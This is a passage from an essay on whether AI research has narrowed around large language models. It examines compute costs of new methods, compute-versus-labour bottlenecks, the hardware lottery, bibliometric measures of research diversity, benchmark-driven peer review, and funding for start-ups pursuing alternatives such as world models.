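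Barnett's figures are estimates of how much compute researchers used, which may be well above what they needed, so they don't prove that good ideas now require that much. Researchers with a thousand chips tend to use all of them, and Barnett points out that a shortage would push them to run smaller experiments and abandon them sooner.

### The cost of failed experiments

The figures are too low in another respect, because Barnett counted only the experiments reported in successful papers and left out the failures and false starts that came before. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives some idea of how large that omission could be. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two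 much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released.

These figures are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the money. Even so, these companies spend several times as much on finding out what works as on final runs. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai (which it calls by its older name, Zhipu AI) can borrow many ideas from larger rivals but still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

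Unreported experiments would matter for the transformer only if they had used an enormous amount of compute. Even if they had used a hundred times as much as the reported training, eight H100s could run them all in about two weeks.

Barnett also left out later work that confirmed a method at larger scale, earlier work that the method built on, methods that companies kept secret, and everything after pretraining, including training in step-by-step reasoning. His catalogue also includes only methods that succeeded. An idea that looked mediocre because it needed more compute than its inventor had would not have been used in Llama 3, and so could not appear in the catalogue.

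### Ideas that look unremarkable in a small test

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that such ideas could exist. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) and measured how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

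The reason lies in how fast each design improves. Some error in predicting text is unavoidable, because people don't write predictably. The rest falls roughly as

avoidable error = *a* × *C*^(−α)

where *C* is the compute used in training and *a* and α are constants for each design. If two designs have the same α, one always needs the same multiple of the other's compute. If one has a larger α, its advantage keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger α for the transformer. Extending the two curves, they estimated that its advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of notable models in 2017, and that even an early transformer would have had a 350-fold advantage at the scale of 2023.

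A new method could do worse than the standard one in a small test but better in a large one. Suppose its efficiency relative to the standard method doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, and at 10^17 FLOP it is only half as efficient. It would draw level at 10^18 and be eight times as efficient at 10^21. A group that could run only the smallest test would drop it. In such cases, more compute can help by revealing the value of an existing idea. Deep learning, whose value took more than forty years to become clear, is arguably the largest example.

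The transformer itself doesn't fit this pattern. It was already about eight times as efficient in an easy test, and using eight chips, its inventors saw that it was better. Small experiments showed that it was worth pursuing, though not how valuable it would eventually be.

The balance between model size and data is a better example. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla work, listed in the table, showed that the amount of text should grow just as fast as the model. The two recipes do about equally well at the scale of the 2020 experiments, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the later one was 3.7 times as efficient by the scale of 2023. The Chinchilla work took about 2,600 times as much compute as the transformer paper, by Barnett's figures. Later researchers traced the original mistake partly to how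 the OpenAI team counted parameters and set up its training runs, so more careful small experiments might have caught some of it.

An AI researcher gave another example in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews with five current and former employees of leading companies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots usable, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have helped GPT-1 or GPT-2. If so, nobody could have shown that it was useful before there were models about the size of GPT-3.

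Gundlach and colleagues also removed the smaller changes that researchers have made to the transformer since 2017, and found that these changes gave about the same benefit at every scale they tried. Most reduced the compute needed by less than half. Small tests are therefore fairly reliable for the steady improvements that make up most research, but least reliable for changes to the basic design, which are more likely to produce a breakthrough.

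The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, so the estimates for 2017 and 2023 depend on the curves continuing far beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little published advice on how to scale an LSTM, whereas the field has spent years learning how to scale transformers. Better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers, as they might for any neglected approach.

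### Compute or labour as the limit on research

If many good ideas have yet to be tested at a large enough scale, a lack of compute should be holding back the laboratories. Forethought's interviewers asked the five researchers about this in March 2024, using a thought experiment. Each employee of an AI company gets 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labour, while its compute grows only at the usual rate.

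Most of the researchers thought the time needed to run experiments would then be the main limit. One said their experiments were already waiting in a queue. The researchers expected progress to be between 2 and 20 times as fast. In Jones's equation, this corresponds to a λ between 0.10 and 0.44. That range is low, though its upper end is close to the 0.39 estimated for computer chess. The interviewers found the five researchers through their own contacts and thought the five probably expected faster progress than most of their colleagues did.

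The answers depended on the size of the experiment. For small experiments, writing the code usually takes longer than running it, so extra labour would allow many more of them. It would help less with large experiments. One researcher expected a change of approach comparable to the transformer within three to ten years, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work that change would prompt.

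Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per employee when employees become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If it is above 1, either input can largely stand in for the other. If it is near 0, a company needs both in fixed proportions, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

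Using the total compute available for research, they estimated a value of 2.58, which suggests that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips. They then assumed that a useful experiment must be nearly as large as the company's biggest training run, so a laboratory with ten times the research compute can't run any more experiments than before if it also trains models ten times as large. Under this assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

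Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. Figures that Wu later compiled with Denain suggest that companies spend three to nine times as much on everything else in research and development as on final runs. The fixed ratio also keeps the number of near-full-size experiments constant in Whitfill and Wu's data, even though their second model is meant to measure that number's effect. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

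Research compute has grown far more than the workforce since 2012, which is evidence against the simplest version of the compute limit, in which researchers always need raw compute and labour in fixed proportions. If that were true, labour would long ago have become the only limit, and researchers would not still be asking for chips. This objection does not apply to the version in which experiments must keep up with the largest models, because laboratories have needed much more compute just to run the same number of experiments.

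The newest reviews do not settle how much compute a new idea needs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed and say the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they could work with twice the labour or twice the compute.

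OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents at the company were working 3.1 days for every day that a member of the research staff worked. The number of experiments per experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so the agents may not account for the whole increase. The company expects compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

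One episode suggests that a shortage of compute already matters. In August, new security rules cut the chips assigned to one type of training on OpenAI's newest class of models by 59% within a week. Researchers quickly moved the company's other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. A lab short of things to test would have left more of the chips idle. But nothing in the report suggests that unconventional approaches benefited.

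Better judgement can replace some compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI systems and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems and compared how much experimental compute each needed to reach a given score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). For a laboratory with a long queue of experiments, this has about the same effect as doubling its chips. The test covers only the choice of experiments on an assigned problem, so it doesn't measure whether the system would pick an unfashionable problem itself.

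The shortage of compute is most serious for researchers improving the largest models, because their experiments have to resemble those models. A researcher with a different approach has no such model to match, so she can run her first tests with about as much compute as the transformer's inventors used. At that stage, she is more likely to lack colleagues than compute. Compute becomes her main problem later, when the small tests look promising and she has to show that the method keeps improving at larger scale.

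### The hardware lottery

All of this assumes that a given chip is equally useful for every method. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020), then at Google, disputed that in her essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if other ideas are better.

Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for a long time. Researchers had worked out the standard way to train them by the 1980s, and by 1989 LeCun was using one to read handwritten digits. But ordinary processors do only a few things at a time, and a deep network needs a vast number of multiplications that can run in parallel. The popular programming languages for AI at the time, LISP and Prolog, were also a poor fit because they were suited to hand-written rules and logic.

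Manufacturers developed graphics processors (GPUs) for video games, to draw many points on a screen at the same time. In the 2000s, researchers found they could also use GPUs for neural networks. According to Hooker, a Google team used 16,000 conventional processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same job with a handful of GPUs.

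She also gives the more recent example of capsule networks, which may be losing out now. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed them in 2017 to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles more reliably. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but slowly on the chips that most AI researchers use, because much of their computation does not involve multiplying large tables of numbers. It is hard to tell whether the idea is bad or just poorly suited to those chips.

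The usual reply is that modern AI chips are general enough to help with many methods. Deep learning succeeded on GPUs, which were not made for neural networks. GPUs have since also run physics simulations, image generators and programs that predict protein shapes. Most proposed alternatives to LLMs, including LeCun's, are also neural networks and can use the same chips.

The hardware lottery does not fully explain the transformer's success either. Transformers suit parallel chips better than LSTMs, which have to read one word after another. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the two designs by number of operations rather than running time, the transformer still did much better.

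The reply is weaker for methods that need a different kind of calculation, and it may get weaker as chips become more specialised. Nvidia's H100 already contains a part called the Transformer Engine. Software widens the gap, because LLMs have had years of work on making their calculations run well on existing chips, and a new kind of system starts without it. Of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue, 13 make the same mathematics run better on the available machines. FlashAttention, for example, gives the same results as the standard calculation but uses the chip's memory more efficiently.

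Using chips inefficiently is a bigger obstacle to large training runs than to small experiments. As a rough calculation, suppose a method can use only 0.4% of a chip's maximum speed, compared with 40% for a transformer. A university group could still repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper at that rate, though they would take eight H100s about two weeks instead of three and a half hours. Almost nobody would pay for a run the size of GPT-3's, which would take a thousand H100s about two and a half years instead of nine days. If chips' performance per dollar keeps rising about 30% a year, falling prices would take more than seventeen years to make up the hundredfold difference.

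Poorly suited chips are a much greater obstacle to proving a method at scale than to trying it out. They most hinder methods that also look unremarkable in small tests, because those methods most need large runs. Brain-like computing and some kinds of symbolic search may be among them, though nobody can be sure without testing them.

AI coding agents may let a researcher with an unusual method write fast software for it without a team of specialists. The chip itself is harder to change. Hooker estimated that developing a new one costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. Companies now spend far more than that on data centres, but investors will want evidence that the method works at scale before they pay for the chip, and the inventor may need the chip to get that evidence.

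## Whether AI research has become less varied

If careers, chips and peer review all favour the leading approach, AI papers should have become more alike. Several groups have tried to check this by computer analysis of thousands to millions of papers. LLMs have clearly taken over a large part of the field within a few years. It is less clear whether the rest of the field has shrunk, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as variety.

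### How researchers measure variety

Most studies begin by sorting papers into topics. The simplest way is to count the papers whose title or keywords contain a certain phrase. A topic model instead finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "patient", "clinical" and "healthcare", and describes each paper as a mixture of these groups.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, distinguish three aspects of variety: how many topics a field has, how evenly its papers divide among them, and how much the topics differ. A common measure of evenness adds up the squares of the topics' shares:

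concentration = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

One measure of variety in AI research is the chance that two papers picked at random are on the same topic. With four topics of equal size, the chance is 25%. If one topic grows to 70% of papers and the others shrink to 10% each, it rises to 52%.

Concentration doesn't measure how different the topics are. The Rao-Stirling index does, by taking the average distance between the topics of two randomly chosen papers. Suppose a field has four equally sized and completely different topics, each a distance of 1 from the others. The index is then 0.75, because a quarter of the pairs share a topic and have a distance of 0. If the four topics are instead branches of LLM research, only 0.2 apart, the index is 0.15, though concentration is 25% in both cases.

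Another method skips topics and compares papers directly by how often they use each term. The usual measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, runs from 0 for papers with identical term frequencies to 1 for papers with no terms in common. If two papers have a fraction *s* of their text in common and nothing else,

distance = √(1 − *s*)

so papers that share 10% of their terms are about 0.95 apart.

All these methods depend on published text, and companies keep some of their research secret. Klinger and colleagues guessed that the missing work was mostly applied and that including it would have made AI research look narrower. Topic labels can also hide variety, because a paper that proposes a new way for an LLM to learn from experience counts as one more LLM paper, even if the idea could one day replace the transformer. Many topics are defined by a problem, such as translation or reading medical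 scans, so the list of topics may hardly change if researchers in twenty areas drop their own methods and adopt deep learning.

### Citations in large fields

The best-known evidence that a field's growth can entrench old ideas comes from citations. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. It found that the more papers a field published in a year, the more likely its most cited papers were to remain the most cited.

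Chu and Evans think overload is one cause. When readers and reviewers have too many new papers to judge each on its merits, they place them by their relation to well-known work. Authors respond by tying their papers to famous ones, and an idea that fits nothing familiar is less likely to get published, read or cited. New ideas can also keep one another from spreading, which Chu and Evans explain by comparing a field to a pile of sand. When grains fall slowly, one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall fast, many small slides interfere with one another and none gets far.

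The table gives their estimates for fields of two sizes. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it but not the work it built on.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to join the top 0.1% (papers from 1980) | 9 years | Under 1 year |
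| New papers that are disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| New papers that rank among the 5% most disruptive | 8.8% | 0.6% |

In electrical and electronic engineering, the largest field in the data, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share that went to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

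Fields usually grow as they age, so maturity may explain some of this. A young field may try many directions, settle on a fruitful one and grow because of it. Chu and Evans say in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they cannot rule this out directly. When they allowed for the calendar year and for lasting differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation in the table's first row by only 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would add 0.18, little more than a third of the gap in the table. Longer reference lists may also account for part of the fall in disruption, since a paper that cites more sources is more likely to cite the older work too.

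An unchanging list of most cited papers doesn't prove that a field is stagnant, either. Chu and Evans point out that the most cited paper in molecular biology, which describes a way to measure protein, has been the same one since 1982. The field has moved on anyway. AI researchers may keep citing the transformer paper for decades in the same way.

AI research is now a big enough field for these effects to matter. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, quote a count of more than 4,000 new AI papers a month in 2023, or about 50,000 a year. But AI may be partly exempt. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the citation study, makes an exception for new tools that a small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning. If so, a new AI method that quickly gives good results can still spread, but one that needs years of work before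 it outperforms any existing method would have much more trouble.

### Stalled variety before the LLM boom

Klinger and colleagues first released their study in 2020, when critics of concentration worried about deep learning as a whole. They collected 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review, and picked out those on AI. They used a topic model to identify 750 topics in the abstracts and kept 557 after discarding those that were generic or hard to interpret.

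Evenness and the Rao-Stirling index both rose strongly after 2012, then stalled from 2017. Another index, which adds up the distances between topics regardless of how many papers each has, began rising earlier and rose more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues repeated the work with a different topic model, a different definition of AI papers and equal samples from each year. The results were generally similar, though some versions showed a decline at the end of the period.

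Despite the paper's title, its main finding is that the variety of AI research rose and then levelled off. By these measures, AI research was more varied in 2017 than in 2012, although deep learning had taken over much of the field in between. A likely reason is that deep learning spread to many new problems, and research can cover a wider range of problems while using a narrower range of approaches. Topics in computer vision, language, security and health became more prominent, while topics related to symbolic methods and older kinds of statistical learning became less so.

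Klinger and colleagues repeatedly sampled 1,000 AI papers that involved a company and 1,000 that did not, and the company papers were less varied on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendations and graphics processors. Academics worked more on health, law and ethics, and on methods outside deep learning, such as algorithms that imitate swarms.

The evidence is thinner for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for how many papers each had published. All twelve estimates based on evenness or the Rao-Stirling index suggest that companies do less varied research, but only three are clearly distinguishable from zero. The organisations with the least varied research included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft. Being at the forefront of the leading approach may therefore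 matter as much to how varied an organisation's research is as being a company does.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) suggests that the change began at the most prestigious conferences. It compares papers from NeurIPS and ICML with 579,973 other papers on machine learning. After the deep learning conference ICLR started in 2013, papers at NeurIPS and ICML became more like those at ICLR, while other machine learning papers became less like them. Six traditional topics also declined at the top conferences before declining elsewhere. Studies of the top conferences alone may therefore exaggerate how uniform the field is, but they may also show early where it is heading.

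### LLM papers at the main conferences

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers the LLM boom, using keywords that a program extracted from 80,814 papers. The papers appeared between 2017 and 2025 at five leading conferences: ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, ACL (for language) and CVPR (for computer vision). Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing the phrase "language model". The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or 19% of that year's papers, up from less than 4% in 2022.

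Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, jumped as LLMs did, from almost no papers before 2021 to 2,101 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban call these jumps phase transitions, because a topic stays marginal for years and then surges within one to three. Such jumps suggest that the field can still take up new ideas. They also fit Chu and Evans's finding that papers in large fields rise to prominence almost at once or not at all.

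At the five conferences, the growth of research on language models and diffusion models has so far mostly reduced other subjects' share of papers, not the number published. Excluding papers on those two subjects, the conferences published about 14,000 papers in 2025, at least 60% more than in 2022. Papers on reinforcement learning rose from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, slightly faster than the conferences' total. NeurIPS also continued to publish many papers on established subjects such as optimisation and graph neural networks, which work on data about connections between things.

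Language research comes closest to absolute crowding out. At ACL, papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022, although the conference published three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Papers on some other tasks, such as correcting grammar or working out which meaning of a word a writer intends, have levelled off or fallen in number. But LLMs can do all of these tasks, so researchers have less reason to build a separate system for each, and a fall in papers on any one of them is a poor measure of how many approaches to AI survive.

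Two groups of topics provide more evidence about that. The table shows three kinds of work on LLMs and, in the last two rows, possible alternatives to LLMs.

| Topic | Papers in 2023 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation (an LLM looks up documents before it answers) | 1 | 97 |
| Multimodal LLMs (which also handle images or other data) | 0 | 67 |
| LLM agents (which carry out tasks in many steps) | 1 | 51 |
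| State space models | 3 | 42 |
| World models | 4 | 40 |

State space models are an alternative to the transformer. They keep a compact memory as they process a text, so doubling the text's length roughly doubles the work, whereas it quadruples the work a transformer does to compare every word with every other. World models predict how a situation will change after an action, which LeCun says LLMs cannot do. The number of papers on each grew at least tenfold in two years, while the number with a language-model keyword grew fourfold. The two together still made up about 0.4% of the papers in 2025.

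These counts depend heavily on labels. Khanbayov and Kurban found 3,720 papers in 2025 with any keyword containing "language model", but only 1,296 under the single label "large language models". Some papers on alternatives will also use different words. And much recent research on reinforcement learning is about training LLMs, so that topic's growth partly reflects growth in the leading approach.

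A small number of papers is also weak evidence that a topic has no future. ACL had only five papers under the label "large language models" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, though part of that increase reflects a change of name from "pre-trained language models". Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether early growth could predict such surges. Using data up to 2021, they set criteria for topics that were new, growing fast and present at several conferences, and 71 topics met them in 2022. Only 19 of those (27%) had at least tripled by 2025, though that was twice the rate for all the topics they followed.

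### Growing similarity in computer science

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 for 20.9 million terms based on the titles of Wikipedia pages and sections. For each field and year, they then drew 100,000 random pairs of papers and calculated the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the two papers in a pair. The table shows how fast this average changed, in thousandths per year. A negative number means papers became more alike.

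| Field | Change a year, 2015–2022 | Change a year, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 |

Over the ten years, the distance fell by about 0.016 in computer science, 0.002 in physics and almost nothing in mathematics. Random pairs of papers have so little in common that their distance is always close to 1. By the formula given earlier, a fall of 0.016 means that the average pair came to share roughly three more percentage points of their terminology. The change was modest but steady.

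Bekkerman and colleagues studied the most common terms in computer science papers and concluded that the field was converging on deep learning and generative AI. Papers were already becoming more alike in 2015, and the trend slowed slightly after 2022, just as LLM papers became much more common, which is evidence against blaming LLMs. When the researchers compared all the words in the papers instead of only the technical terms, they found a similar decline in variety but no clear change in its speed.

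The result covers all of computer science, so it could arise even if AI research has not narrowed. Suppose AI grew from 40% to 70% of computer science papers. The chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 16% to 49%, and the average distance between papers would fall even if AI papers differed as much as ever.

Some of the similarity may also come from format. Bekkerman and colleagues first found a steep fall in variety in the health and life sciences, then traced most of it to standard passages about licences, data and authors' roles. The table shows the figures after they removed 105 such phrases. They made no such correction for computer science, where papers have also become more standardised. The share of papers that follow one common order of seven sections rose from 1% to 19% over the decade.

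### Lock-in, agreement or new variety

Klinger and colleagues warn that a field may settle on one approach too early. Nearly all cars came to use combustion engines, and the nuclear industry settled on a reactor design that suited the military better than civilian users. In both cases, the drawbacks became clear only after switching had become expensive. They also argue that new technology often comes from unusual combinations, so a uniform field has fewer ideas to combine. For example, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, combined deep learning with a much older method of searching through possible moves.

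Agreement can also mean that researchers have learned something. They left separate systems for translation or grammar because one model could do all those jobs, and they took up diffusion models within about three years of seeing what the method could do. Researchers who act on their results won't give every approach an equal share forever. The long, gradual decline that Bekkerman and colleagues found looks more like a slow move to deep learning than a sudden rush after ChatGPT. But researchers also agree when they copy one another, and a count of papers can't distinguish copying from learning.

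Meanwhile, LLM research has become more varied. In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences into over 300 topics. Step-by-step reasoning, the handling of long texts and training on people's preferences each passed 200 papers a year by 2025, while translation and graph networks were flat or falling. The 2025 counts may be too low because the collection is probably incomplete for that year, with far fewer papers than for 2024.

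How much this new variety helps depends on the breakthrough. Step-by-step reasoning came from LLM research, and continual learning might too. But if LLMs have a limit that no amount of work on them can remove, all these branches share it.

The Rao-Stirling index could help show whether AI research has become less varied if someone applied it to AI papers since 2020 and measured distances between methods instead of subjects. It would then rise if researchers were trying different kinds of system, but not if they were only finding new uses for one kind. The available counts show only that alternatives have a tiny share of papers at the main conferences and that this share has recently grown.

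### Judging papers by benchmark scores

Some researchers blame the way the field judges papers. A new method usually has to beat the best existing score on a standard test, and Karl and colleagues argue that this discourages risky ideas, because people who have to publish regularly choose projects that are unlikely to fail. They offer this as a conjecture and admit that some of their own papers have been rejected for uncompetitive results.

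Karl and colleagues also complain about duplicated work. Methods that fail to beat the record are rarely published, so other groups spend time and compute on the same failures. They compare the field to a reinforcement learning program that never receives negative feedback. Pre-registration, in which researchers publicly announce an experiment before they run it, reduces this waste in some sciences but has not caught on in machine learning.

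In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) wants reviewers to judge machine learning papers by their ideas. He cites Koch and Peterson's description of benchmarking as an "epistemic monoculture" that favours certain tasks and pushes other goals aside. He also objects to what he calls a complexity premium, the habit of treating large models and elaborate experiments as signs of serious work. Small groups cannot afford such experiments, so their ideas may never reach anyone who could develop them.

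Under Diaz-Rodriguez's proposal, an author states an idea about how a system works, predicts what pattern it should produce in a real model, and designs an experiment to look for that pattern. His example is the idea that an LLM stays closer to a prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer. An author could test this with 200 documents, prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a few older models. As a check, the author could also test a network of a different design, which should not show the pattern. Diaz-Rodriguez says reviewers today would probably reject such a paper and ask for tests on the newest models.

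Diaz-Rodriguez also discusses several objections. One is that researchers can unconsciously design a small experiment to confirm what they already believe, whereas a shared benchmark is harder to manipulate. Another is that machine learning is engineering, so performance is what matters. He answers that small experiments can be just as rigorous if they have clear predictions and good checks, and that engineers also need to understand why their systems work.

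Benchmarks also help researchers with unfamiliar methods. A clear win on a respected test can get a newcomer noticed among 50,000 papers a year. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, got attention this way in 2012. Reviewers who judge ideas without scores may prefer those that resemble familiar ones.

Diaz-Rodriguez's proposal would help only some unfamiliar methods. He would value an idea for the patterns it predicts in modern models, and all his examples concern neural networks. This would let people who want to explain or improve existing systems publish with much less compute. Someone who proposes a different kind of system may have nothing to predict about a transformer, and would still need the people and machines to build their own system.

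## Who gets the researchers, the chips and the money

Anyone who wants to build a different kind of system needs people and chips, and the LLM boom helps set the price of both. Suppose 2,000 of a field's 10,000 researchers work on alternatives, and some years later 3,000 of 100,000 do. Their share has fallen from 20% to 3%, but their number has risen by half. If salaries and chip prices have tripled, a fixed budget buys a third as much research as before, and the 3,000 cost four and a half times as much to employ and equip as the 2,000 did. A falling share or a rising headcount can therefore mislead about how much research gets done.

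A dollar buys more chip performance every year, but in Barnett's catalogue of new methods, the compute used to develop a typical method grew so much faster that the cost of developing one almost doubled every year. At that rate, a budget that paid for seven methods would pay for only one three years later. The catalogue covers successful work on LLMs, and someone with a new approach can start with much smaller tests. The rising cost is therefore mainly a problem for people who have to compete with LLM researchers on LLMs.

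### Start-ups that look beyond LLMs

Much of the visible money for alternatives goes to neolabs, research-first start-ups that raise large sums before they have a product or much revenue. Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* lists twelve of them, including LeCun's AMI Labs, which is building world models and has raised $1.03 billion. A world model that generates video has to predict every pixel, whereas LeCun's design compresses what it sees into a summary that leaves out unneeded detail, then predicts how that summary will change. In an early test at Meta, described in *Transformer*, a robot controlled by one such model moved objects it had never seen before.

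*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's argument that a small child learns more by watching the world than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. AMI's models are therefore still neural networks, but they differ from LLMs in their training data and in what they learn to predict. Some researchers doubt that a separate world model is needed. In one experiment that Transformer describes, a small GPT trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal picture of the board and used it to play. In another, transformers gave nearly flawless driving directions for New York, but their internal map was full of impossible routes.

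World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has raised $1.2 billion to build models that generate three-dimensional scenes. Odyssey raised $310 million for world models in a round that included Amazon and the investment arms of the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). Current models of this kind represent physics poorly. World Labs has written that they show "what a viewer would see, not what is", and Odyssey's chief executive compares today's models to GPT-2.

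Getting beyond that stage will take far more data, and these companies can't simply collect it from the internet the way LLM developers collected text. The most useful data is first-person video of ordinary tasks, so start-ups pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook or do laundry. A billion dollars may therefore buy less progress on a world model than it would have on an early LLM.

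Ineffable Intelligence departs further from LLMs. Its founder, David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero and led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, has raised $1.1 billion to build systems that learn entirely by trial and error, without imitating human data. LLM developers also use reinforcement learning, but they apply it to a model that has already gained most of its knowledge from human writing. Silver's method worked for board games because they have clear rules and a winner. In most real situations it is hard to tell which action deserves a reward, and his company has not yet shown that the method works there.

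Two much smaller funding rounds went to different designs. Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million to combine an LLM with a symbolic reasoning system. Its co-founder Yuan Cao compares an LLM to a net that still has holes however tightly it is woven. In the company's demonstration, its system proposed a material layered like a butterfly's wing to make a sheet strong, light and flexible. Transformer's journalists gave an ordinary LLM the same problem and got a similar answer, so the demonstration is weak evidence that the combined system works better.

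The other is Arlequin AI, a Paris company that raised €28 million (about $32 million) for what it calls topological neural networks. Dotson (2026) explains in *Arlequin AI raises €28M to build novel AI models* that these networks learn from connections among many items at once, such as the people, places and messages on thousands of devices seized in a terrorism investigation. Arlequin wants its design to use much less compute, but it is aiming more at investigation and security work than at general intelligence.

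### How much of the money goes to alternatives

The largest sum went to Sutskever's SSI, and it is the hardest to classify because SSI has not published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it is an alternative to LLMs or an improvement of them. SSI had raised $3 billion before July 2026, when it announced a "substantial" investment by Nvidia. Neither company disclosed the amount (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Reuters reported $5 billion, citing people familiar with the deal, according to TechNews' *傳輝達砸 50 億美元，投資 OpenAI 共同創辦人新創公司* (2026). Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup* (2026) gives the same figure and adds that Nvidia gains access to SSI's closely guarded research. SSI expects to have ten times its present compute within a year, saying "our research is worth scaling".

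Flapping Airplanes is also hard to classify. It raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion by October, with a couple of dozen staff and no product, according to *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026). It says it aims to train large models on less data and keep chips from standing idle. The founders say that even a 10% gain from every chip would be worth a great deal, which would be equally true of chips running LLMs. But Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, groups the company with developers of energy-based models. Such a model scores each complete answer on how well it satisfies a set of constraints and searches for the one with the best score, whereas an LLM writes its answer one word at a time.

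Some new laboratories have not announced a break with LLMs. Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop in August 2026, and it closed a $1.2 billion round in December. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that the company aims to build AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering. Dina (2026) reports in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* that Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors, raised $110 million to adjust the instructions, tools and choice of model that a customer uses for each task. Its system works with existing models and sometimes modifies them.

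The table adds up the rounds. It includes the reported $5 billion from Nvidia.

| Relation to LLMs | Start-ups | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| A different method, or an LLM joined to one | AMI Labs, World Labs, Odyssey, Ineffable Intelligence, Unreasonable Labs, Arlequin AI | $3.7 billion |
| Undisclosed or unclear | SSI, Flapping Airplanes | $9.2 billion |
| No stated departure | Discovery Loop, Noeri | $1.3 billion |

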